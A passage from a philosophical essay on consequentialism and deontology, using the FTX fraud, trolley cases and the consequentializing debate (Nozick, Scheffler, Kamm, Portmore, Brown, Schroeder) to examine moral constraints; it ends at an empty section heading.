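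In ordinary cases the argument establishes more than the usual defence of firm rules, on which the owner should merely think of fraud as wrong. If an act is wrong when its expected consequences are worse than those of an alternative, and the owner's evidence includes his record of mistakes, then the fraud is wrong by the act-consequentialist's own criterion, because its expected consequences are worse once he allows for those mistakes. But a deontological claim would forbid the fraud even if its expected consequences were better, whereas Hare agrees with the archangel, who would commit it in that case.

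### Whether people trust those who follow rules

A consequentialist has another reason to follow firm rules if people are more willing to trust those who do. An exchange, for example, can't operate unless strangers trust it with their money.

The psychologists Jim Everett, David Pizarro and Molly Crockett tested this in five studies published in 2016. Participants read about people who had given different answers to dilemmas such as whether to push a large man off a footbridge to save several others. They rated those who refused to sacrifice one person to save several as more moral and trustworthy, and preferred them as partners. They also trusted these people with more money in a game where one player hands money to another, the experimenters increase the sum, and the second player decides how much to give back. But participants did not simply prefer rigid people, since in a story about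 a badly wounded soldier whom the enemy would torture, they favoured the person who would respect the soldier's wishes, even if he asked to be killed.

In a related experiment published in 2021, Everett and a much larger team studied 23,929 participants in 22 countries during the Covid-19 pandemic. Participants read about leaders who took different positions on pandemic dilemmas, and they trusted a leader less if he was willing to harm some people to help more, for example by denying ventilators to older patients. Participants also voted on which leader would donate money to charity on their behalf, though the leader could keep some of it for himself. Leaders who endorsed sacrificing some people for others received fewer votes.

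The same study found that leaders gained trust by saying that everyone's welfare counts equally, wherever they live, which is also a utilitarian idea. People apparently trust someone who wants to help everyone, as long as he doesn't seem willing to use them to do it. This may help explain why a man who promised to give his fortune away attracted customers easily.

These experiments measured whom people trust, not whether that trust is deserved. In 2018 Valerio Capraro and colleagues tested both. Participants expected people who refused to drop a man through a trapdoor to be more generous and trustworthy in games with real money, but those who refused were no more so than the others. The experiments also concerned opinions about killing and rationing, and it isn't clear how well their results apply to bank deposits.

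For a consequentialist, then, the evidence supports having a reputation for keeping rules. Actually keeping them is the safest way for an exchange owner to earn that reputation, but a competent fraud can have it for years, as Bankman-Fried did. Lena also has less reason to rely on an owner who tells her he keeps the rules only because of their effects. Hodgson thought act-utilitarians could not rely on one another's promises for much the same reason.

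### Acting as if deontology were true

Richard Yetter Chappell, a philosopher who defends utilitarianism, thinks many people are drawn to deontology because they confuse a good practical rule with a theory of why the rule is good. He considers "Don't violate rights, even if you think it's for the best" an excellent rule, and thinks utilitarians should follow it because that will do more good than trusting their own calculations. He describes three ways someone convinced of this might live.

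1. He might keep his consequentialist beliefs and follow the rule, knowing that it is useful. This is Hare's view in all but name, and Chappell prefers it.
2. He might act and speak as if deontology were true while knowing that it is false. Chappell calls this deontic fictionalism.
3. He might get himself to believe that deontology is true, because the belief would have good effects.

Chappell models fictionalism on the attitude of some Christian philosophers, who doubt that their religion is literally true but still attend church and recite its creeds because they think doing so is worthwhile. A deontic fictionalist can say that it is wrong to steal from customers even for a good cause. He means that it is wrong according to deontology, which he treats as a useful story, and saying so expresses his support for the rule. Chappell offers fictionalism to people who find it hard to think on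 two levels at once. He also thinks it removes any practical reason to choose the third option, since people can get the benefits of deontology without believing anything false. Fictionalism needs no secrecy, unlike the esoteric morality of de Lazari-Radek and Singer, because Chappell recommends it openly.

Critics object that such a rule will fail when it is most needed. Suppose the owner learns one night that Alameda will go bankrupt by morning unless he lends it the deposits. If he believes that the money belongs to Lena and that this settles the matter, he has nothing to calculate, but if he sees the rule as a useful tool, he will wonder whether it is still useful now that his company and all his future donations are at stake. Williams similarly objected to Hare that people could not regard their deepest moral feelings as mere devices for producing good results and still have those feelings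 in full strength when they acted.

Chappell answers that people brought up to be honest needn't become less honest when they learn why honesty is useful. He mentions that his own strong aversion to dishonesty has survived his utilitarian beliefs. Similarly, many recovering alcoholics know that a single drink would probably do little harm, and that their rule against it is only a means to staying sober, but they refuse it because they don't trust their reasoning when they want a drink. Someone who understands why he has such a rule should see a crisis as more reason to keep it, since his judgement will be at its worst then.

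Believing in deontology doesn't always prevent fraud either. Most deontologists accept that bad enough consequences can justify breaking a rule, and a frightened owner could persuade himself that losing thousands of jobs would be bad enough. I know of no study that tests whether people who believe that rules matter in themselves break them less often under pressure than people who value them for their effects. FTX doesn't provide that comparison because, if Ellison's testimony is accurate, Bankman-Fried had rejected the argument for adopting a useful rule, rather than adopting one and abandoning it in a crisis.

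Recovering alcoholics, however, usually have help from friends and meetings, and keep no alcohol at home. An owner who doubts his own resolve can likewise put customers' deposits with an independent custodian and hire auditors who would notice if the money moved. FTX had almost no such safeguards. John Ray, who took over the company and had earlier supervised the liquidation of Enron, told the bankruptcy court that he had never seen "such a complete failure of corporate controls". Anyone who holds the rule against fraud for consequentialist reasons has an especially strong reason to want such controls, because by his own theory he is likely to talk himself out of the rule.

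With those controls in place, the fictionalist may be as safe to leave money with as anyone else, but he is less able to explain why taking it would have been wrong. He can tell Lena that he would have deceived her and put her savings at risk, and mean it, because utilitarians count her losses as much as anyone's. But suppose he had been certain of returning her $10,000 and had used it in the meantime to save a life. He would still have wronged her in the story he tells, but by his own beliefs he would have done what he had most reason to do.

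## Killing one person to prevent five killings

A consequentialist could avoid that result by counting the wrong done to Lena as bad in itself, in addition to anything she loses. This would also protect the surgeon's patient if the wrong counted for enough, but only because the five are ill, and illness doesn't violate anyone's rights.

*Personal Sovereignty and Our Moral Rights to Non-Interference* (Burri 2016) describes a version of the footbridge case without this difference. A killer has tied five people to a trolley track and sent a trolley towards them. Suppose Nadia is standing on a bridge over the track, next to a very large man called Hugo. If she pushes him off, the trolley will kill him and stop. If she does nothing, it will kill the five. Pushing Hugo would violate his right not to be killed, but if Nadia doesn't push him, the killer will violate the same right of five people.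 The worse such violations are, the stronger Nadia's reason to push Hugo seems to be.

Many people still think she must not push him, even if she is certain of the facts and nothing else is at stake. If they are right, the prohibition on killing is a constraint. It is difficult to explain how a constraint could hold even in cases like this, and philosophers call this difficulty the paradox of deontology.

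### Side constraints and a "utilitarianism of rights"

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the American philosopher Robert Nozick distinguished two ways of taking rights seriously. One is to minimize violations, giving more weight to serious ones. He called this a "utilitarianism of rights", because it still aims at the best total but measures respect for rights instead of happiness. On this view, Nadia should push Hugo. The other is to treat rights as side constraints, which limit what people may do in pursuit of any goal, including reducing violations. On this view, she must not push him.

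Nozick favoured side constraints because people are separate from one another. Someone who goes to the dentist accepts some pain to avoid worse pain later, and she gets the benefit herself. Pushing Hugo uses him for the benefit of five other people, and there is no larger social being that bears the loss and gets the benefit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* points out that utilitarians need not believe in a social being. They can hold that it is rational to reduce harm wherever it occurs, and that the visit to the dentist is just one case of this, in which the same person bears the pain and gets the benefit.

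Nozick saw that his view might look irrational. He asked of any constraint C, "If nonviolation of C is so important, shouldn't that be the goal?" In *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982), Scheffler argued that nobody had found a good answer.

Scheffler mainly argues that whatever makes killing Hugo objectionable also makes the five killings objectionable. If the trouble is that Nadia would treat Hugo as a mere means, the killer is treating five people that way. If it is terrible for one human being to attack another, five such attacks are at least as terrible. Hugo has only one life and nothing will compensate him for losing it, but this is also true of each person on the track. A fact about people that makes it bad for them to be victims cannot explain why Nadia should allow five victims instead of one. This seems to be a decisive objection to Nozick's appeal to separateness, if that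 appeal is meant to justify the constraint by itself.

Scheffler thinks explanations that start from the agent do little better. A common one is that Nadia is more responsible for what she does than for what she fails to prevent. He replies that this restates the constraint, so it can't be the reason for it. Another is that killing is so objectionable that morality should have a rule forbidding it completely. But nobody would kill if everyone obeyed a rule to minimise killings, either. The two rules differ only when somebody is going to kill anyway, and it is hard to see why people who find killing so objectionable should then refuse to reduce the number of killings.

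Philippa Foot denied that pushing Hugo would produce a better state of affairs. She thought that people with the virtue of benevolence compare outcomes when deciding, for example, whether to rescue a small group or a large one. But where justice forbids an act, she thought non-consequentialists could give no clear meaning to calling its outcome "better". Scheffler answered that people often describe a dilemma by saying that violating someone's rights would do more good, and that they seem to understand one another. He also pointed out that the puzzle doesn't depend on the phrase "better state of affairs", since there will be five killings if Nadia does nothing and one if she pushes Hugo, and killings are morally wrong.

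Scheffler traced the puzzle to an ordinary idea about rationality, that someone who wants to achieve a goal should, other things being equal, choose the option that achieves it better. Egoists accept this idea as readily as consequentialists do, so someone can find constraints puzzling without assuming consequentialism. Scheffler didn't conclude that there are no constraints. He admitted that in some moods cases like Hugo's impressed him more than the failure to explain them, but he thought the failure should worry anyone who believes in constraints.

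### Counting rights among the goals

In a 1982 article, the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen proposed including respect for rights among the goals that people should promote. He imagined a gang of racists who plan to beat up a shopkeeper, Ali, in a secluded place. Ali's friend Donna can warn him only by breaking into another man's office to find out where he is going. Under a strict side constraint against breaking in, she would have to let the beating go ahead. A utilitarian might have to approve of the beating if the gang were large enough and enjoyed it enough. For Sen, the beating is bad because it violates Ali's rights, however much the gang enjoys it, and Donna may commit the smaller violation to prevent the larger one.

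This is clearly the right result for Donna, and it shows that some constraints must have low thresholds. But the same reasoning supports pushing Hugo. Suppose each death is 1 unit of harm, and violating someone's right to life adds more. The table gives the total harm from each choice in the transplant case, where the five are ill, and in the bridge case, where a killer has attacked them.

| Extra harm from each violation | Transplant: kill one | Transplant: refuse | Bridge: push Hugo | Bridge: refuse |
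|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 9 | 10 | 5 | 10 | 50 |
| 99 | 100 | 5 | 100 | 500 |

Giving more weight to rights soon protects the surgeon's patient, but it never protects Hugo. Pushing him always does a fifth as much harm as refusing, and as the weight increases, the difference between the two totals grows from 4 units to 400. A consequentialist can count anything a deontologist condemns as a bad outcome and recommend minimising it, even by doing it when necessary. Rawling, in *Deontology*, reports that he and David McNaughton call this strategy "the consequentialist vacuum cleaner".

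A consequentialist who wanted to protect Hugo might try to rank Nadia's one killing as worse than the killer's five. A smaller case from Nair's *A Fault Line in Ethical Theory* illustrates the difficulty most clearly. Unless Mary murders one innocent person, Sally and Tim will each murder another. Let *m*, *s* and *t* be how bad it is for Mary, Sally and Tim to commit a murder. Forbidding Mary's murder requires *m* > *s* + *t*. But the constraint applies to everyone. If Sally could prevent murders by Mary and Tim by committing one herself, forbidding hers would require *s* > *m* + *t*. Adding the inequalities gives *m* + *s* > *m* + *s* + 2*t*, so *t* must be negative, which would make a murder by Tim a good thing.

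The contradiction disappears if each person has her own ranking, a different proposal that Sen also explored. It would also disappear if a killing done to prevent other killings were worse than five ordinary murders. That claim is hard to believe, because Nadia would be trying to save five people, while the killer is trying to kill them. The claim also assumes that killing to prevent killings is wrong, which the consequentialist was supposed to explain.

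### The status of being inviolable

Frances Kamm connects the constraint to something valuable in a different way, and Thomas Nagel (1995) defended a similar view in *Personal Rights and Public Space*. They argue that the constraint gives everyone a higher moral status, that of being inviolable. People are more inviolable when there are fewer circumstances in which others may harm them without their consent.

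This status depends on what others may do to a person, not on what they actually do. Even if the trolley kills the five, it was still wrong to kill them, and saving them would not make them more inviolable. But if Nadia were permitted to push Hugo, everyone, including Hugo and the five, would be someone whom others may kill to prevent more killings. As Burri explains, this answers the charge that the constraint defeats its own purpose. Forbidding Nadia to push would defeat that purpose if it were to reduce killings, but not if it is to express how inviolable people are, because minimising violations would not make anyone more inviolable.

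This argument seems to justify the constraint by the value of inviolability, but it gives an act-consequentialist no reason to spare Hugo. Suppose that being inviolable is worth 100 units to each of the six people. If they have that status, they have it whether or not Nadia pushes him, so the same 600 units count on both sides of the comparison, and pushing him still results in four fewer killings. The value of the status could matter only if one were comparing whole moralities and asking whether it would be better for the true morality to include the constraint.

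Even if it would be better for the constraint to be true, it might not be true. It would be good if there were a happy afterlife, but that is no evidence that there is one. Nagel used the same example and acknowledged that it is odd to argue that something is true because it would be better if it were. But he thought such an argument might have a place in ethics, where the conclusion isn't a factual claim and the fact that one morality makes for a better world might be some reason to accept it. He meant that a world in which people are inviolable is better in itself, even if more of them die violently, not that people would behave better if they believed in the constraint.

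This reply isn't persuasive. Rule-consequentialists can appeal to the value of a code because people can choose which code to teach, and teaching it has effects. But nobody can choose whether it is true that Nadia may push Hugo. Someone who already thinks there are constraints may reasonably be glad that they exist, but that gives someone who doubts they exist no reason to change her mind.

Defenders of inviolability can avoid the problem by starting from what people are like. Warren Quinn, whom Burri quotes, argued that a person's body and mind are parts of him, so he should have the main say over what happens to them. If others could kill him whenever that would be best for everyone, morality would treat him as "a cell in the collective whole". Burri adds Kamm's suggestion that people also matter because they can suffer and care whether they live. Their ability to run their own lives supports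 the constraint, while their capacity to suffer supports preventing as many deaths as possible, and the second may outweigh the first when enough lives are at stake. This helps explain why the constraint would have a threshold, though not where. But Quinn's argument is no longer consequentialist, because it bases what people are owed on what they are. He explicitly denied that they have this authority because it promotes their welfare.

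### Being worth saving

Kagan replied to Kamm in 1991 that the constraint lowers everyone's status in another respect. If Nadia may push Hugo, each of the five is worth saving even by killing someone. If she may not, they are less "saveable", as Kagan put it. Kamm needs to explain why being inviolable shows how important a person is but being saveable does not.

People who thought only about their own safety would choose to be saveable. Suppose the six know that one of them will be on the bridge and five on the track, and each is equally likely to be the one on the bridge. Each then has a five in six chance of dying if the constraint holds, and a one in six chance if Nadia may push the person on the bridge. Scheffler suggests that some people's attachment to constraints may partly reflect a sense that they are unlikely ever to be on the track. Well-off people in safe places can protect themselves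 from most dangers, but they would face a new one if others were allowed to harm them for the greater good.

Kamm answers that permitting the push would lower the status of the five along with Hugo's. They would survive, but as less important beings. Kagan can reply that they would be more important in another way, since others would have to do more to save them. It is hard to see how comparing the two kinds of status could settle this, because someone who already thinks that Nadia must not push Hugo will consider inviolability more important, while someone who thinks she should push him will give more weight to being saveable.

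Michael Otsuka made a related objection. If people are sovereign over their own bodies, they should be able to enforce their rights. A victim who may not defend himself, and whom nobody else may defend, hardly seems sovereign. Otsuka suggested that a right might also be more enforceable if others were allowed to protect it by harming innocent people. Allowing Nadia to push Hugo would then weaken one part of everyone's sovereignty and strengthen another, and with five lives at stake the gain might exceed the loss. Burri replies that sovereignty includes the right to fight off attackers but not a right to use innocent bystanders. This is a natural place to draw the line, but people who doubt that it is wrong to push Hugo will want a reason for drawing it there.

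*The Paradox of Deontology* (Bruns 2021) argues that the paradox is two puzzles. The first is how it can be rational to condemn killing and yet forbid someone to minimise it. Inviolability solves that puzzle, because Nadia couldn't increase it by pushing Hugo. But that solution raises the second puzzle, which is why she should care about anyone's status when five people are about to die. Bruns answers that people's moral standing has priority over what happens to them. He makes this view coherent, which was his main aim, and says he isn't trying to convert a radical utilitarian.

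### What rule-consequentialists can say

Rule-consequentialists can forbid the killing without relying on inviolability. They would compare a simple rule against killing innocent people with one that allows it to prevent more killings. If people taught the second rule would kill more innocent people in total, the simple rule is better even by the standard of minimising killings, and it is rational to teach it for that reason. Scheffler mentions this possibility in a footnote but sets it aside because his book is about act-consequentialism.

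The comparison is closer here than in the transplant case. Suppose a correct use of the exception kills one person and saves five, and a mistaken use kills one person and saves no one. Counting only these deaths, the exception saves more lives than it takes if more than one use in five is correct. Scheffler also notes that people have less to fear from neighbours who may kill only to prevent killings than from neighbours who may kill to prevent any death. Most people will never meet a killer whom they could stop by killing someone else, whereas hospitals routinely treat patients who need organs.

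Other effects favour the simple rule. Fear and haste make mistakes likely, as they did for the exchange owner, and the exception would help murderers to recruit other people. A man who wanted Hugo dead could threaten to kill five strangers unless Nadia killed Hugo, and if she had learned the exception, she would do it. Suppose that each year the exception saved 40 lives in cases like the one on the bridge, but successful threats caused 50 additional deaths. The simple rule would then save more lives. These numbers are invented, but such threats would become more common if they worked.

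So a rule-consequentialist can plausibly tell Nadia that pushing Hugo is wrong. She will probably find the explanation even stranger than Rosa found the case for leaving Victor's coat alone, because the rule exists to reduce killings and by following it here she allows four more than necessary. Hooker's reply to the charge of incoherence applies here too, but it doesn't give her a reason that someone concerned only about killings would accept.

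The constraint would also depend on how people respond to what they learn. Scheffler imagines an Infallible Optimizer, a machine that always correctly predicts whether a killing would minimise deaths overall, and people who are physically unable to kill without its approval. The machine would block a killing that would increase total deaths by encouraging further threats. No one would be killed by mistake, and people would have little reason to fear a rule that permitted the approved killings. Unless the rule distressed them too much to live with it, the best code would probably let Nadia push Hugo, and he would lose his right against her even though he was innocent and had not agreed to die.

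Scheffler thinks people may still feel that such a killing would be wrong. He says that once the fear of mistakes and abuse is set aside, this feeling is only an intuition without a foundation, and those who reject constraints need not accommodate it until someone finds one. This is too quick, because the judgement that fewer killings are better is also an intuition, and consequentialists don't usually wait for a foundation before relying on it.

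### A claim on the agent

Many deontologists would say it was a mistake to look for a value that the constraint promotes. Hugo has a claim against Nadia that she not kill him. Each person on the track has the same kind of claim against the killer, who is about to violate all five. They may also have a claim to Nadia's help, and she should certainly stop the trolley if she could do it by wrecking her own car. But none of them has a claim that she use Hugo's body, so she would violate a claim by pushing him but not by refusing.

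Hurley's *Paradox of Deontology* (2013) describes the common-sense view that everyone has the same obligation not to violate others, and that preventing other people's violations doesn't release anyone from this obligation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Nozick, the paradox arises only if killing is wrong because its results are bad, and if the badness of several killings adds up to more than the badness of one. Nozick rejected both assumptions.

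Scheffler would reply that the puzzle needs only the weaker assumption that fewer killings are morally preferable. A deontologist can accept this, and perhaps even let a bystander hope for fewer killings, while denying that Nadia may use any means to bring about what is preferable. People ordinarily reason this way about friendship. T. M. Scanlon observed in 1998 that someone who betrayed a friend to make several new ones would not be showing how much he valued friendship. Part of valuing friendship is being loyal to the friends one has. Similarly, part of respecting people's right to life may be not killing them, and someone who killed Hugo to increase total respect for that right would have misunderstood what respect involves.

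This is a good answer to the charge of irrationality. The idea that one should achieve a goal as fully as possible applies only to goals, and Scanlon's example shows that people can care about something without treating it only as a goal. The example doesn't prove that the right to life is one of these things. Scheffler objected that the appeal to personal responsibility restated the constraint, and he could say the same about Hugo's claim. The deontologist can only answer that every explanation has to stop somewhere, and that "he has a claim against you" is no worse a place to stop than "fewer killings are better".

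This explanation also competes with the consequentialist justifications, because it makes the constraint depend on Hugo's claim even where a different rule would save more lives. It explains why Hugo in particular could complain if Nadia pushed him, and why his complaint would not depend on whether other people could be trusted with exceptions.

It has more trouble explaining why the constraint should ever give way. Most deontologists think that Nadia should push Hugo if the killer were about to murder a million people. Yet none of the million has a claim that she use Hugo's body either. If adding up deaths was irrelevant when five people were at risk, the deontologist has to explain why it matters now. Nozick asked whether side constraints give way to prevent "catastrophic moral horror", but wrote that he hoped largely to avoid the question.

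## Writing the constraint into the agent's own goals

Some consequentialists think deontologists already agree with them. A typical deontologist says that Nadia must not push Hugo off the bridge to stop a killer from murdering five people, but that she should push him if the killer were about to murder a million. Someone would behave in exactly this way if she wanted there to be few killings and wanted much more strongly not to kill anyone herself. If Nadia ought to have these goals, she should leave Hugo alone in the first case and push him when enough lives are at stake, because in each case that best achieves her goals.

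James Dreier described the general method, which philosophers call consequentializing, in 1993. It counts whatever features of an act a moral theory considers relevant among the act's consequences. If the theory forbids breaking promises, a broken promise becomes a bad consequence, and if the prohibition is absolute, no other consequences can outweigh it. Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, calls the result a consequentialist counterpart, a theory that requires people to bring about the best outcome and agrees with the original about which acts are right and wrong. The method works only if an act's outcome includes the act itself, since otherwise the fact that Nadia killed Hugo could not make the outcome worse.

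### Two agents and two rankings

Suppose that on another day Nadia and the killer, Oscar, change places, so that Oscar could kill one person to stop Nadia from killing five. The table uses the assumption that each of them should count a killing they commit as 10 units of harm and a killing by anyone else as 1.

| Outcome | Harm in Nadia's ranking | Harm in Oscar's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Nadia kills one, which stops Oscar | 10 | 1 |
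| Oscar kills five | 5 | 50 |
| Oscar kills one, which stops Nadia | 1 | 10 |
| Nadia kills five | 50 | 5 |

When Nadia is on the bridge, she chooses between the first two outcomes. Killing Hugo counts as 10 and refusing counts as 5, so she should refuse. When Oscar is on the bridge, he chooses between the last two, and by his own ranking he should also refuse. But if he had to use Nadia's ranking, which gives special weight to her killings, killing one person would count as 1 and refusing as 50, so he would have to kill. Her ranking therefore protects her potential victim but not Oscar's.

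The earlier case of Mary, Sally and Tim raised the same problem. Mark Schroeder's *Teleology, Agent-Relative Value, and 'Good'* (2007) describes the usual solution, which is to give each person a separate, agent-relative ranking.

Some philosophers deny that this is necessary. Dougherty (2011) argues in *Agent-neutral deontology* that some versions of deontology do not require each person to be specially concerned with her own acts. Portmore (2021) describes one such view in *Consequentializing Constraints*, on which everyone's most important goal is that nobody break a promise in order to prevent other broken promises. An equivalent view about killing would let Nadia and Oscar share a ranking, but it faces the earlier objection to treating a killing meant to save five people as worse than five ordinary murders.

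*Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View* argues that agent-neutral consequentialism can include constraints because moral theories assess outcomes from a first-person perspective. Perhaps Nadia and Oscar could then share a ranking that puts "I kill one" below "someone else kills five", much as they could share the goal of winning a race. But Nadia's victory would be Oscar's defeat, so in practice they would be aiming at different things.

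### Killing now to avoid killing later

Nadia's ranking gives the wrong answer when the five killings would also be hers. In one of Frances Kamm's cases, someone has set a bomb that will kill five people, and he can save them only by shooting a sixth person and placing the body over the bomb. Suppose Nadia set the bomb and Hugo is the sixth person. By her ranking, shooting him counts as 10 and letting the bomb go off counts as 50, so she ought to shoot him. But planting the bomb doesn't give her a right to kill Hugo, just as Thomson's surgeon didn't gain a right to kill the young man by poisoning his other patients.

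Hurley reports in *Consequentializing and Deontologizing* that Jennie Louise and others would solve this by making the ranking relative to the time as well as to the agent. Nadia might count 10 units for a killing she would commit by what she does now, and 1 for any other killing, including those that result from what she did last week. Shooting Hugo then counts as 10 and the explosion as only 5, so she should not shoot him. Oddly, the same five deaths counted as 50 last week, when she was deciding whether to set the bomb.

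The change also helps with a poison case that Portmore adapts. In it, Nadia has given Valentino two doses of a slow poison, and Yasmin has given Vladimir and Vasily one dose each. Nadia then finds two doses of the antidote, enough to save either Valentino or the other two men. If she counted each of her own killings as 10, she would save Valentino to avoid becoming a murderer, and let two people die instead of one. If she gives extra weight only to what she does now, Valentino's death counts as 1 and the other two deaths count as 2, so she should save the two, which is surely right.

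Promises don't fit this pattern. Joe has promised to help Mark, Bill and Frank move house in the same week, but discovers he can help either Mark or the other two, not all three. Most people would think he should help Bill and Frank. Suppose Mark is moving on Monday and the others on Friday. If Joe gave a promise he breaks now a badness of 10 and one he breaks later a badness of 1, letting Mark down would score 10 and letting the others down would score 2, so he would have to help Mark. A theorist who wants the usual verdicts must therefore count timing when ranking killings but not when ranking broken promises.

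Portmore handles both cases more neatly. He thinks Nadia's goal should be to avoid treating people as mere means, which roughly means using them in ways they have not agreed to and could reasonably refuse. She already treated five people this way when she set the bomb, and nothing can undo that, but she can still avoid treating Hugo this way. Joe has not yet broken any of his promises, so he can still minimise the number he breaks.

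He also thinks Joe's case shows that constraints come from each person's special responsibility for what he does, rather than from the status of the potential victims. Joe may let Mark down to keep his own promises to Bill and Frank, but not so that David can keep his promises to them. I don't think that conclusion follows. When Joe made all three promises, Bill and Frank have claims against him just as Mark does, and since he can't satisfy all three, he should satisfy two. When David made the promises to Bill and Frank, their claims are against David. A deontologist who starts from what each person is owed can therefore explain both verdicts.

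### Why consequentialize at all

Dreier wanted to remove what he saw as a stigma on defenders of ordinary morality, who seem to have to say that people are sometimes required to do less good than they could, which sounds paradoxical. If their theory has a consequentialist counterpart, they can answer that they also want to maximise the good but have a different view of what it is. Dreier concluded that "every moral view is consequentialist". Louise reached a similar conclusion in *Relativity of Value and the Consequentialist Umbrella* (2004) and thought the remaining question was whether value is the same for everyone or relative to each person.

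Portmore makes the more ambitious claim that constraints are easier to understand as goals people ought to have than as limits on how they may pursue their goals. One of his reasons is simplicity. Someone who breaks a trivial promise to save a life should still feel some regret, which suggests that keeping the promise was one of the goals she ought to have had. Someone who can save a life without breaking any rule should do so, which suggests that saving lives is another. If deontologists need these goals anyway, and weighting them properly can produce all the right verdicts, they don't need a separate set of constraints.

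He also argues that whenever people act intentionally, they are trying to make the world go a certain way, even if they only want to go for a run. It would be strange if Nadia were morally required to pursue an aim but forbidden to do what would best achieve it.

Portmore's remaining argument concerns cases where there may be no fact about whether someone would be breaking a rule. Lupe said at a party that she would vote for a certain candidate, but she was so drunk that it is indeterminate whether she made a promise. A rule against breaking promises then doesn't settle whether she may vote for someone else. Portmore thinks she should have the goal of making it definitely true that she has broken no promise, and weigh this goal against the good of electing a better candidate.

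Goals seem better suited to Lupe's problem than strict rules. The argument from simplicity is weaker, because weighting the goals brings back most of the complexity. Portmore says that the goal of not treating people as mere means has "some sort of general but non-lexical priority", so enough of something else can outweigh it. On his view, Nadia may murder one person to prevent more than *m* murders by other people, or more than *n* of her own, where *m* is larger than *n*, but he doesn't say what either number is. A deontologist who wrote the same thresholds into a list of constraints would have just as much left to explain.

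### What a single ranking cannot represent

Brown proved that some moral theories have no consequentialist counterpart. He makes consequentializing as easy as he can by requiring only that the two theories permit the same acts, not that good consequences explain why those acts are permitted. But he assumes that consequentialism uses exactly one complete ranking of possible worlds, and that the permitted options in every choice are the highest-ranked ones. He shows that a theory can be put in this form if and only if it meets three conditions.

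1. **Agent neutrality.** Two people choosing between the same worlds are permitted to choose the same ones.
2. **No moral dilemmas.** At least one option is always permitted.
3. **Dominance.** If one option is permitted and another is forbidden when both are available, the second is never permitted when the first is available.

The constraint on killing fails the first condition. If Nadia and Oscar were choosing between a world where only she kills someone and a world where only he does, each would have to choose the world where the other kills. An absolute ban on violating rights fails the second condition if someone can face a situation where every available action violates a right.

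Brown illustrates the third condition with a theory that permits any option at least 80 per cent as good as the best one. If the options are worth 120, 100 and 80, a person may choose 120 or 100 but not 80, so the ranking must put 100 above 80. But if the options are worth 100, 80 and 60, she may choose 100 or 80, so the ranking must put those two level, and no single ranking can do both.

Dreier could reply that he never promised to use a single ranking. Brown considers combining everyone's rankings into a single ranking of pairs of worlds and people, but finds that there are too many ways to do this. If we doubled every number in Oscar's column of the table, his outcomes would compare differently with Nadia's, but neither of them would have to do anything different. Since nothing determines which combined ranking is correct, there is no single thing, "the good", that everyone ought to maximise.

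This is less damaging than it sounds, because Dreier can give up the single ranking and still represent Nadia's constraint. Brown accepts that "consequentialism" has no single correct definition. The other two limits would also matter little to someone who claims only that every *plausible* theory has a counterpart and who, like Brown, finds moral dilemmas implausible. He thinks the limits help consequentialists, since a view compatible with every possible moral theory would be empty.

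### What "good relative to Nadia" could mean

Giving everyone a separate ranking makes it less clear what the rankings measure. The numbers in Nadia's column cannot stand for how good each outcome is, because the outcome with five murders gets a higher number than the outcome with one. They also cannot stand for how good each outcome is *for her*. People sometimes have to keep a promise even when doing so leaves them much worse off, and a consequentializer must then say that the outcome in which they keep it is worse for them but better relative to them.

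Mark Schroeder doubts that anyone understands the "good-relative-to" relation apart from the theories that use it. Saying that Nadia's killing is worse from her point of view doesn't help if it means she believes it is worse than Oscar's five. If their places were reversed, Oscar would believe the same about his own killing, and they cannot both be right. Schroeder imagines a rival theory that says everyone ought to bring about whatever is most "orange-relative-to" them. If "good-relative-to" is only a name for whatever gives the right verdicts, the two theories are the same, yet nobody finds the orange one appealing. Physicists introduced electrons in a similar way, but their case for the theory didn't rely on people already thinking that electrons were good.

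Consequentialism is appealing largely because of the idea that it is always permissible to bring about the best outcome. Defenders of agent-relative value say that they can accept this idea too. In *Not So Promising After All* (2006), Schroeder argued that they can't if "best" means "best relative to the speaker". If Nadia said that everyone may bring about the best outcome, she would mean the best by her own ranking, so she would be permitting Oscar to kill one person to stop her from killing five, which the constraint forbids. If "best" instead means "best relative to whoever is acting", there is no contradiction, but this is no longer the idea that people found attractive, which was about a single ranking for everybody.

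One reply is that an outcome is better relative to Nadia if it is fitting for her to prefer it, and simply better if it is fitting for everyone to prefer it. But then, if one murder is better than five, it is fitting for everyone, including Nadia, to prefer one murder even if she commits it, so her ranking would no longer rule out killing Hugo. Schroeder does not consider this objection conclusive, but defenders have to revise either their account of goodness or the assumption that fewer murders would be better.

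Portmore's later version avoids the problem by relying on preferences instead of goodness. An act is permissible if no alternative has expected results that the agent ought to prefer. Following Foot, he thinks people should sometimes prefer a worse outcome. For example, he ought to prefer that his own daughter be saved rather than a stranger, even if saving the stranger would be slightly better impartially. This is easy to understand, and I think it answers the complaint that agent-relative rankings are meaningless. But few people who think it is always permissible to do what is best have in mind a worse outcome that someone ought to prefer.

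### Three arguments that sound like one

S. Andrew Schroeder, in *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, shows that consequentializers have been defending different conclusions.

1. **The intuitive argument**, which he finds mainly in Portmore's work, is that a deontological theory becomes more plausible when one consequentializes it, because it keeps its verdicts and gains an attractive structure.
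2. **The assimilation argument**, which he finds in Dreier's, is that the deontological theory and its counterpart were the same theory all along.
3. **The pragmatic argument** is that putting every theory in the same form makes them easier to compare and to apply to cases of risk, whether or not consequentialism is true.

The first two are incompatible, because a theory cannot be more plausible than itself. The intuitive argument also depends on how much you value what the new structure leaves out. A Kantian who thinks killing Hugo is wrong because it fails to respect him may agree that maximising has some appeal and still find her own explanation more convincing.

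The assimilation argument rests on Dreier's suspicion that we have no concept of a good outcome apart from that of an outcome we should choose. Andrew Schroeder answers with a view that Nozick described, on which people should maximise the happiness of all living beings but may not sacrifice one human being for others. Happiness comes in degrees, and one creature's gain can make up for another's loss, whereas the constraint only divides acts into permitted and forbidden ones. So someone who holds this view has good reason to use the word "good" for happiness alone, and to say that goodness is only one of the things that make an act worth choosing.

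The pragmatic argument is harmless to deontologists, but a common form of it, which puts all acts in a single ranking, has a drawback. A doctor who secretly vaccinates children against their parents' wishes may act wrongly and still produce better results than any permissible act would. A single ranking might place her act just below the permissible ones, next to that of someone who gives slightly too little to charity. Both acts are correctly ranked as wrong, but the ranking doesn't show that the doctor's act did more good than any permissible one.

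### From a ranking to a reason

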